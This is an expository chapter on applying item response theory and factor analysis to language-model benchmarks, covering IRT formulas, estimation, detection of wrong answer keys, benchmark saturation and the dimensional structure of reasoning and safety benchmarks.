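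Psychometricians developed IRT in the 1950s and 1960s, and examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination now rely on it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reviews its use in language technology. Lalor and colleagues applied IRT to test sets in that field in 2016. In 2021, Vania and colleagues used it to compare test sets, and Rodriguez and colleagues used it to filter out items that no system could solve.

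### From one item parameter to four

The Rasch model gives each item a single number, its difficulty b:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the chance that a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 0.5. A model with θ = 1 has a 0.73 chance of passing an item with b = 0 and a 0.27 chance of passing one with b = 2.

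A second model, with θ = 0, has success probabilities of 0.50 and 0.12 on the same two items. On both items, the first model's odds of success are 2.72 times the second's, because the odds ratio is e^(1 − 0) at any difficulty. *Models*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, calls this property specific objectivity. If the Rasch model fits, any set of items should give the same comparison between two models, apart from chance error.

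The two-parameter formula adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Take two items that both have b = 0. As ability goes from −1 to 1, the chance of success rises from 0.12 to 0.88 if a = 2, but only from 0.38 to 0.62 if a = 0.5. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) follows the common practice of not allowing a to be negative, so that more ability never lowers the chance of success. Under this rule, an item with a wrong key cannot have the falling curve that its data call for, and it tends to end up with an almost flat one. (The same paper writes the formula as aθ + b, which turns b into easiness, so readers need to check the sign before comparing difficulties across papers.)

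In both formulas, a very weak model has almost no chance of success. That is wrong for multiple-choice items, where a model can guess. The three-parameter formula therefore adds a floor, c. The four-parameter formula also adds a ceiling, d:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

| Letter | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Ability | The model's position on the scale |
| b | Difficulty | The ability at which the chance of success is halfway between floor and ceiling |
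| a | Discrimination | How steeply the chance rises around b |
| c | Guessing parameter, or floor | The chance of success for a very weak model |
| d | Ceiling | The chance of success for an arbitrarily strong model |

Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter formula, setting c = 0 as well gives the two-parameter formula, and setting a = 1 as well gives the Rasch model. For an item with a = 1.5, b = 0.5, c = 0.25 and d = 0.95, the chance of success is 0.32 at θ = −1, 0.60 at θ = 0.5 and 0.88 at θ = 2.

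Barton and Lord proposed the ceiling in 1981 to allow for careless mistakes by able people. On a benchmark, a low ceiling can also result from a wrong answer key, which even a perfect model will rarely match.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The responses do not determine where zero lies on the ability scale or how large a unit is. If an analyst adds 50 to every ability θ and every difficulty b, each difference θ − b stays the same. If the analyst multiplies every ability and difficulty by 10 and divides every discrimination a by 10, a(θ − b) stays the same. Neither change alters the predicted probabilities, so every version fits the data equally well.

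Analysts have to set the scale by convention, usually by giving the abilities of the tested models a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0 is then the average for that pool of models, so if the pool gets stronger, 0 represents a higher ability. Abilities from separate analyses are comparable only if something links them, such as shared items. Some versions of the formula also include a constant of 1.702 for historical reasons, and this changes the size of every discrimination value.

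Differences in θ are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model with θ = 1.8 is not twice as able as one with θ = 0.9. The Stanford AIMS Lab compares the scale to degrees Celsius for this reason. In human testing, researchers have to assume that equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, because each person normally answers each question only once. A language model can answer the same question many times, so researchers can estimate its chance of success on a single item directly and check whether the chances fit together as the formula requires. For example, if one model has a better chance on mathematics items and another on coding items, no single ability scale will fit, and the analyst has to consider several latent abilities.

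### Estimating abilities and items together

Neither the abilities nor the item parameters are known at the start, so an estimator has to find both from the response matrix. The usual starting point is the likelihood, the probability of the observed responses under a given set of values. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its logarithm is

ℓ = Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over every model and every item. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make ℓ as large as possible. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, do this by alternation. Their program holds the items fixed and improves the abilities, then holds the abilities fixed and improves the items, resets the scale to its convention, and repeats until the values settle. They warn that the program may settle on values that are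 not the best overall. An item that every model passes has no finite estimate at all, because a lower difficulty always fits slightly better.

Bayesian estimators avoid infinite values by starting from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the responses are considered. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many sets of values that are plausible given both the prior and the responses, and the spread of the draws measures the uncertainty. Variational inference is faster and approximates the distribution of plausible values with a simpler one.

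Neural estimators use a network to produce the parameters. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called PSN-IRT. One small network takes the identity of a model and outputs θ, and another takes the identity of an item and outputs a, b, c and d. The four-parameter formula combines these into the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to fit the recorded answers. The networks don't use the question's text, and adding it made predictions slightly worse.

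PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80% of the answers held back from training, against 71% to 72% for the likelihood, MCMC and variational estimators with the same formula. The researchers also ranked the models separately on two halves of the held-back data. The rank correlation between the halves was 1.00 for PSN-IRT and 0.97 for most of the other estimators. This difference is small, because with 12 models a correlation of 0.97 means that the two rankings disagree on the order of one pair out of 66.

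The gain in prediction is more substantial, though it may have little to do with neural networks. Each item's four parameters had to be estimated from about seven answers, and safeguards against overfitting in the training procedure may have kept the estimates from becoming extreme. With so few answers per item, using all four parameters instead of difficulty alone raised PSN-IRT's accuracy only from 79.5% to 80.0%.

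### Item information and standard errors

An item is most useful for measuring a model when a small difference in ability would make a large difference to the chance of success. Item information, also called Fisher information, measures this. For the two-parameter formula it is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

For an item with a = 2 and b = 0, P is 0.5 at θ = 0, so the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. At θ = 2, P is 0.982, so the information is 4 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.07. A model that strong will almost certainly pass, so a pass adds very little information about its ability.

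High discrimination concentrates information in a narrow range. An item with a = 0.5 and b = 0 never provides more than 0.06, but at θ = 3 it provides 0.037, while the item with a = 2 provides only 0.010. Guessing also reduces information. For the four-parameter formula,

I(θ) = a² (P − c)² (d − P)² / [(d − c)² P(1 − P)]

For an item with a = 2, b = 0 and d = 1, the information at θ = 0 falls from 1 when c = 0 to 0.6 with four answer options (c = 0.25) and 0.33 with two (c = 0.5).

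Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is

SE(θ) = 1 / √(I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

Suppose a benchmark has 25 items, all with a = 2 and b = 0. For a model at θ = 0, the total information is 25 and the standard error is 0.20. For a model at θ = 2, the total information is 1.77 and the standard error is 0.75. Measuring the stronger model as precisely as the average one would take about 354 such items, which is why designers of shorter tests choose items by their information.

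Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, turn standard errors into a degree of confidence that one model is better than another:

P(θ₁ > θ₂) = Φ((θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the 25-item benchmark, if two models have estimated abilities of 0.25 and −0.25, the confidence that the first is better is about 96%. If their estimated abilities are 2.25 and 1.75, the gap is the same but the confidence is only 67%. A single reliability coefficient for the whole benchmark would hide this difference.

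These standard errors treat the item parameters as known. The true uncertainty is larger when those parameters are estimated from a few dozen models, or when local independence fails.

### Equal accuracy, different ability

Under the two-parameter formula, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ at which

Σ aⱼyⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

The responses enter only through the left-hand side, which is the model's score with each item weighted by its discrimination. Suppose a test has four items with b = 0, where items 1 and 2 have a = 2 and items 3 and 4 have a = 0.5. Model X passes only items 1 and 2, and model Y passes only items 3 and 4. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the weighted score is 4 out of 5 for X and 1 out of 5 for Y. The estimated abilities are 0.86 and −0.86. (With only four items, each has a standard error of about 0.93, so this particular gap could easily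 be chance.)

Takayama and Shimizu found the same effect in real data. They analysed MMLU records from a leaderboard with thousands of entries, scoring each model on an item by the probability it assigned to the correct option. For high-school government and politics, they plotted ability against the average score. The points formed several curved bands, so models with similar averages could differ in ability. One band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral, an open model family. When the researchers weighted the average by discrimination, the bands nearly merged. They point out that this merging results from how the abilities are calculated, so it isn't evidence that the difference between model families has disappeared.

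Followers of Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician behind the Rasch model, object to this departure from the plain score. *Psychometric Modeling with IRT*, a set of teaching materials, distinguishes two traditions. The Rasch tradition regards the separation of abilities from items as a precondition of measurement, while the tradition of Frederic Lord and Allan Birnbaum treats IRT as a flexible set of tools for building tests. When discriminations differ, the separation fails because which item is harder can depend on the model's ability. Suppose one item has a = 2 and b = 0, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. A model at θ = −1 has a 0.12 chance of answering the first correctly and a 0.32 chance of answering the second, so the first is harder for it. For a model at θ = 1, the chances are 0.88 and 0.56, so the second is harder. On the Rasch view, the builder should then repair or replace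 items instead of adding parameters until the formula fits.

A more practical objection is that the weights come from the tested models and can override the builder's intentions. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a discrimination of zero, so they contributed nothing to the ability estimates. The leaderboard recorded probabilities for an immediate answer, with no room for working, so most of the models were probably close to guessing. Faulty questions are unlikely to account for so many zeros. A school that cares about the topics those items cover would not want a score that leaves them out.

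However, the plain score gives an item with a wrong answer key as much weight as a sound one, and the Rasch model does not account for guessing. For a benchmark that people use to report how many tasks a model can do, the plain score on repaired items is easier to defend, and discrimination estimates are most useful for finding the items that need repair.

### Scores that are not simply right or wrong

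Many benchmarks give partial credit, for instance when a language model rates an essay or a program measures how closely a summary matches a reference text. Statistical models for such scores usually keep the logistic curve but use it for the expected score instead of the probability of a correct answer. Balkır and colleagues assume that scores between 0 and 1 are normally distributed around the expected score μ with variance kμ(1 − μ). The constant k measures how noisy the scoring is. It equals 1/a², where a is the discrimination, so low noise has the same effect as high discrimination. The variance is largest at μ = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1, as it does for right-or-wrong answers.

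Scores of different kinds can fit the same formula without being equivalent. Takayama and Shimizu combined their probability scores with right-or-wrong records from HELM, and 22 models appeared in both sources. These models' ability estimates tended to be higher from the HELM records, partly because a model that assigns 0.4 to the correct option and 0.2 to each of three others gets a probability score of 0.4 but a score of 1 when its answer is marked right or wrong.

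### Finding wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel used the ceiling in the four-parameter formula to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Three are factual multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and multiple-choice versions of MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K. The other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) contain preference items, in which a model has to pick the best of two or more answers to a prompt. Such items test language models that act as judges, as well as reward models, which are trained to score answers for use in training other models.

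The researchers collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, six of them reward models. They left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was too similar to another model's. They also removed 137 items on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the non-reward models gave the same answer, leaving 19,164 items.

They estimated the parameters in two stages so that wrong answer keys would not distort the ability scale. First, they estimated abilities from only the 16,300 items with an item–rest correlation above 0.2, fixing the floor of each curve at the chance level and the ceiling at 1. Then they held those abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to every item.

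A low ceiling on an item's curve is a sign of a wrong key, but the estimated ceiling made a poor ranking. For 12,357 items it was almost exactly 1, and for 151 it was almost exactly 0, with no way to tell which of these were the most suspicious. Sometimes the program also settled on a misleading curve. One wrongly labelled item received a ceiling of 0.73, which is not especially low. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compared the results:

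Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model. The curve can only rise with ability or stay flat when the ceiling is 1, but when the ceiling is 0 it falls from c, which is normally the floor, towards zero. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better, so stronger models are less likely to agree with the answer key.

In an invented example, the weaker half of the models agree with the answer key 50% of the time and the stronger half 10%. A curve that cannot fall fits best when it is flat at 30%, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.611. A falling curve can match both groups, which gives −0.509. The difference, Δℓ, is about 0.10, similar to the values for many of the paper's example items.

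Measuring precision required knowing which keys were really wrong. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, read arguments for and against each key and labelled it correct, wrong or subjective. The table leaves out the subjective items.

| Method of ranking | Wrong keys in top 100 | Wrong keys in top 200 | Average precision over the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood contrast (Δℓ) | 98% | 95% | 0.843 |
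| Low item–rest correlation | 98% | 88% | 0.694 |
| Disagreement of the ten strongest models with the key | 89% | 91.5% | 0.761 |
| Low estimated ceiling | 95% | 87% | 0.703 |
| Low discrimination, two-parameter formula | 95% | 72.5% | 0.642 |

The simple item–rest correlation did just as well as the likelihood contrast in the top 100, so a builder who can review only a hundred items would gain nothing from the more elaborate method. The contrast's advantage grows further down the list, with 190 wrong keys in its top 200 compared with 176 for the correlation.

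The 95% depends on a language model's judgement. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, so the method was not simply reproducing that model's answers. However, strong models may share a mistaken belief, in which case a correct key would appear wrong in both the ranking and the labels. The researchers themselves read every item with Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real faults but sometimes accepted a key when "subjective" would have been the better label.

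The contrast was positive for 874 items. GPT-5.4 labelled 81% of these (about 700) wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the more than 18,000 others (roughly 550). The method is therefore good for choosing which items to review first, but a benchmark screened with it may still contain many faulty items.

Land and Bikel traced the wrong labels to three sources. The most common was a mechanical rule for deciding which answer is better. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a short answer with a longer one into which its builders inserted an error, and the answer without the inserted error is always labelled as better. Some of the short answers are useless. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The short answer only restates the task in one sentence, while the longer one contains working code.

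The second source was errors copied from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150, and the multiple-choice version kept that key and did not include 240 among the options. The third source was items without a single best answer. One mathematics item lists the same pair of coordinates as two options that differ only by a space, and the key accepts only one of them.

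The method can also flag items with correct keys. The researchers treated the GPQA Diamond keys as correct because experts had written and checked them, but six of the 165 items had a positive Δℓ. Weaker models seem to have guessed on these items, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. As with a low item–rest correlation, someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the key is wrong.

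On 27 of the items that the researchers had removed at the start, every model other than the reward models disagreed with the answer key. No curve can be fitted to such items, so the researchers read them. They judged that 22 had wrong keys and the other five were subjective.

Wrong keys can also help expose models that have learned a benchmark's labels. On preference items with a positive Δℓ, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The responses alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

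### Difficulty and saturation in existing benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the strongest models are so close to the top of its items' curves that further progress hardly changes their scores. Zhou and colleagues looked for saturation by applying PSN-IRT to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using eight models that were strong at the time and four chosen because they were weaker. For each item they calculated the headroom, the slope of the item's curve at the strongest model's ability. The table gives averages over the items in each benchmark.

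| Benchmark | Difficulty (b) | Ceiling (d) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | −1.16 | 0.95 | 0.0041 |
| HellaSwag | −1.04 | 0.93 | 0.0047 |
| MMLU | −0.84 | 0.89 | 0.0067 |
| GSM8K | −0.79 | 0.92 | 0.0038 |
| HumanEval | −0.64 | 0.90 | 0.0046 |
| BBH | −0.60 | 0.87 | 0.0057 |
| MBPP | −0.35 | 0.82 | 0.0071 |
| MATH | −0.24 | 0.83 | 0.0054 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.0142 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.0089 |
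| TheoremQA | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.0145 |

A headroom of 0.0038 means that, at this slope, one extra unit of ability would raise the expected score on GSM8K by about 0.4 percentage points. Even on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, the gain would be about 1.5 points. Few items in any benchmark had a difficulty above 1, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that even the hardest existing questions are too easy for the best models.

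That conclusion is convincing for ARC-C, HellaSwag, GSM8K and MMLU, where the ceilings are high and the difficulties low, but much less so for TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond. The average ceiling for TheoremQA is 0.50, so the strongest model would be expected to fail about half of the items, which does not suggest that they are too easy. If a model at θ = 3 has a 0.5 chance of passing an item, the four-parameter formula can explain this with a difficulty of 3 and a ceiling of 1, or with a difficulty far below 3 and a ceiling of 0.5. Twelve answers are rarely enough to decide between these. The low difficulties may therefore result partly from attributing the failures to the ceiling.

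Zhou and colleagues interpret low ceilings mainly as a sign of vague or badly designed questions. Land and Bikel suggest that an item may also be too hard for the strongest models in the pool. Their results support this for GPQA Diamond. In a much larger pool that included models from 2026, a falling curve fitted better for only six of the 165 items. This comparison tests for reversed items, not every kind of fault, but it should have flagged more items if a large share of the GPQA Diamond answer keys had been wrong.

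*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using a Rasch-type model with no adjustable ceiling, so that every failure counts towards difficulty. The paper estimates item difficulties by MCMC for 25 benchmarks, using 12 models and up to 32 answers per model and item for the benchmarks that do not involve agents. It then rescales each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and calculates how far its items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.10 for ten of the 25 benchmarks. Average scores on these ten mostly reflect performance in whichever range of difficulty has the most items.

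Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread is a neutral default, and a benchmark for a particular use may need a different spread. Because of the rescaling, the results describe how items are spread within a benchmark, not how hard they are for current models.

The researchers also measured gaps, which are ranges of difficulty that contain no items. They proved that if an AI model improves only within a range no wider than the largest gap, repeated testing on that benchmark cannot reliably detect the improvement. The proof allows a model to improve within one range of difficulty alone. This is impossible under the Rasch model, which the researchers used to estimate the difficulties, because a rise in ability increases the chance of success on every item. Such gaps therefore matter only to the extent that a single ability fails to explain how AI models improve.

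## Exploratory factor analysis: how many abilities a benchmark measures

Exploratory factor analysis is the usual way to investigate whether a single ability explains how models differ. Researchers use it to look for a small number of latent variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among tests or items. It grew out of work by the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence as the reason. The analysis is exploratory because researchers don't specify beforehand which items belong together, as they do when they use confirmatory factor analysis to test a proposed structure.

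### From correlations to loadings

Suppose many models take three tests. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.42. The simplest explanation is that one factor f contributes to every score:

xⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is the standardised score on test j, and the loading λⱼ is the strength of the link between the test and the factor. The term eⱼ covers whatever is peculiar to that test, including measurement error. If these peculiarities are unrelated to each other and to f, two tests can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. The first loading follows from the three correlations:

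λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

So λ₁ is 0.8, λ₂ is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and λ₃ is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor. The shares here are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average.

The perfect fit is not evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The one-factor model can fail once there is a fourth test. If that test has a loading of 0.5, the model implies that it correlates with the first three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If it correlates with test 3 at 0.60 instead, those two tests share something besides the factor, which might be a second ability or just the same answer format. With many tests no solution is exact, so the program picks the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, or those that make the data most probable.

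Many studies of benchmarks use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to maximize its variance. PCA has no error term, so the component includes some of the variance specific to each test. On the same three tests, the first component has loadings of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.77 and explains 66% of the variance, compared with 50% for the factor. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a formatting quirk that lowers some models' scores on one test therefore becomes part of their estimated ability. The difference between the methods shrinks as the number of tests grows, but their percentages are not directly comparable.

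### Choosing the number of factors

Researchers also usually start with PCA when deciding how many factors to keep. Each component's eigenvalue is its variance, on a scale where each test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. For the three tests they are 1.98, 0.59 and 0.43. An old rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but even unrelated tests produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance.

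Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, accounts for eigenvalues that are large by chance. The analyst generates many random datasets of the same size as the real one and keeps factors, starting with the largest, until a real eigenvalue no longer exceeds the random eigenvalue of the same rank. With ten unrelated tests, the largest random eigenvalue is about 1.1 for 3,000 models and about 2 for 30 models, so the first factor needs a much larger eigenvalue to be kept when there are few models.

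### Rotation

When there is more than one factor, different sets of loadings can produce the same correlations. For example, two mathematics tests and two reading tests might correlate at 0.52 within a subject and 0.20 between subjects. Each row of this table reproduces those correlations.

| Description | Loadings of each mathematics test | Loadings of each reading test | Correlation between the factors |
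|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast between subjects | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and −0.40 | 0 |
| Two unrelated factors | 0.71 and 0.14 | 0.14 and 0.71 | 0 |
| Two related factors | 0.72 and 0 | 0 and 0.72 | 0.38 |

Moving from one description to another is called rotation. Analysts usually prefer a rotation in which each test loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the rest, which makes the factors easier to interpret. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin lets them correlate. The direction of a factor is arbitrary too, since reversing every sign on it leaves the fit unchanged.

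This matters for any claim about a general ability. Someone who prefers the first row will report a general ability, while someone who prefers the third will report two distinct but related abilities. More data of the same kind could not show that either person is wrong.

### Items that are only right or wrong

Factor analysis of ordinary correlations between single items may also separate easy items from hard ones, making one ability look like two. This can happen because items with different pass rates cannot correlate perfectly. If 90% of models pass one item and 50% pass another, the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.33, even when the same ability governs both. If 90% of models pass each item, the correlation can reach 1.

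Tetrachoric correlations remove this limit, but the program estimates them one pair at a time, and the estimates may contradict each other. Suppose items 2 and 3 each correlate at 0.8 with item 1 but at 0 with each other. The variance of x₂ + x₃ − x₁ would then be 3 − 1.6 − 1.6 = −0.2, which is impossible. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) ran into this problem with 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines, and only 29 models. The estimates did not form a possible correlation matrix, so measures of fit calculated from them would have been invalid.

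Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) avoids the correlation matrix by working from the answers themselves. With two abilities, the chance of passing an item is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the item depends on each ability and a higher d makes the item harder. For an item with a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.5 and d = 0, a model with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 has a 0.82 chance of success. So does a model with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 3, because in this formula a large amount of one ability makes up for a lack of the other. In the exploratory version, every item may depend on every ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, cautions that extra dimensions may predict answers better without showing what they are dimensions of.

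### BenchMIRT: two dimensions in 16 benchmarks

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies MIRT to 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 items from six general reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The researchers did not label the items as reasoning or safety. The analysis found two main dimensions, which they named general reasoning and safety, and repeated runs gave the same two. The table shows how scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

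| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The clearest safety benchmarks are those that correlate at about −0.9 with the dimension. The correlations are negative because the dimension happens to run in the opposite direction to the benchmarks' scores, so for safety only the size of the correlation matters.

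BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores correlate with general reasoning and are almost unrelated to the safety dimension. In one item, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber. A model can fail it by assuming that old people are bad with phones or by losing track of who did what. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer, and models score higher when they don't supply that knowledge. Models with stronger reasoning tend to know the answers, so they score lower.

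Some benchmarks mix items that measure different abilities. Of the 2,250 WildJailbreak items, 250 are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and these tend to load on the general reasoning factor. The HarmBench items that ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, do too.

The two dimensions are unsurprising, since a set of six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks was likely to produce them. Ai2 acknowledges that another set might produce others. Repeated runs on the same answers produced a stable solution, but they don't show that new models would give the same one, and every model in the study dates from March 2025 or earlier. BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, against 70% for a rule that treats a model as equally likely to answer every item in a benchmark correctly. That rule ignores item difficulty, so even a one-dimensional IRT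 model might have beaten it.

The result for BBQ is more convincing because an older study found a similar pattern. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 with ordinary factor analysis, and BBQ had one of the highest loadings on the factor they called reasoning. Neither study proves that models fail BBQ items because they reason badly. Developers who improved their models' reasoning may also have worked on social bias in the same period, which would produce the same correlation.

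### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Analysing safety benchmarks alone can show whether safety is a single ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 AI models to 5,255 items across eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates, and then analysed the correlations among those estimates. The correlation analysis included only the 134 AI models with a valid score on every retained item.

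One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor solution passed the usual threshold on the comparative fit index, which measures how well the factors reproduce the correlations. Parallel analysis supported three factors in the version that matches the researchers' extraction method, but two in the version based on PCA. The researchers say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

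They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Four benchmarks load on refusal strictness. Three give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and the fourth, OR-Bench-Hard, gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. OR-Bench-Hard loads in the opposite direction from the other three, and its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench lie between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind, if most of the benchmarks in the average give higher scores for refusal. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

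The names of the other two factors are harder to accept. The study lists AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer as tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, the same purpose as HarmBench, but neither grouped with HarmBench. The grouping matches the benchmarks' scoring methods more closely than their purposes.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How answers are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | By language models |
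| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By smaller trained scoring programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By searching for fixed strings of text |

If a text search catches the wording of some models' refusals but not others', AdvBench and Health-ORSC will correlate for a reason unrelated to harm. Each of these factors has only two benchmarks, so the study cannot separate a shared behaviour from a shared marking method. Refusal strictness is better supported, because a shared marking method alone would not make OR-Bench-Hard move in the opposite direction from the other three benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of loading patterns and "not necessarily validated constructs".

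### Items that group by their answer

Factor analysis within a single benchmark can expose a nuisance variable that experts would miss, as it did with the bAbI puzzles about which animals fear which. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* extracted three factors from models' results on these items, then clustered the items by their loadings without using their text or answers.

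| Group of items | Answer "wolf" | Answer "cat" | Answer "mouse" | Answer "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 221 | 225 | 0 |
| Second | 326 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

Every item requires the same deduction, so differences in skill at it would not divide the items by answer, but a tendency to favour one word would. A model that cannot do the deduction and always answers "wolf" passes about a third of the items, and one that always answers "sheep" passes about a quarter. Their totals are close, but they pass entirely different items. With enough such models in the pool, the "wolf" items correlate with each other and form a factor. A second extraction method gave consistent results.

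The same paper found a more welcome pattern in MMLU-Pro, whose four main factors cut across school subjects, so two physics items could load on different factors. The researchers had the language model GPT-5 propose a name for each factor based on the 100 items with the largest loadings on it, then revised the names by hand. They named the first factor "formal, quantitative, multi-step modeling" and the second "domain-specific recall and simple reasoning".

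The researchers then checked their factor names against scores on other benchmarks. If the first factor is formal reasoning, scores on its items should correlate with scores on GPQA and on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and they broadly did. Scores on the recall items correlated less with both. One weakness of the check is that the researchers selected items by the absolute size of their loadings. Models high on a factor tend to fail items with large negative loadings, so averaging those items with the others makes the score a less accurate measure of the factor. The researchers call the evidence descriptive, which seems right.

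### The dispute over a general factor

Researchers now ask whether a single general ability explains language models' benchmark scores, as Spearman asked about human test scores. Scores on human mental tests are nearly all positively correlated, and a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Benchmark scores show the same pattern more strongly, and researchers disagree about what it means.

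Burnell and colleagues argued that language models have several abilities rather than one. They analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks, and three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) explained 82% of the variance. The three factors fit the data poorly, as they expected with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling (predicting the next word), so this training seemed to affect the factors differently.

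*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion from a larger pool. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard, many of them slight variations on one another. They removed entries with near-identical results, then those with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. The data did not support the four narrower abilities they had expected from a theory of human intelligence. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, so some of the correlation may come from the shared format.

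*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten benchmarks in current use. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

One reply is that the general factor just reflects model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between tasks, but most of it remains.

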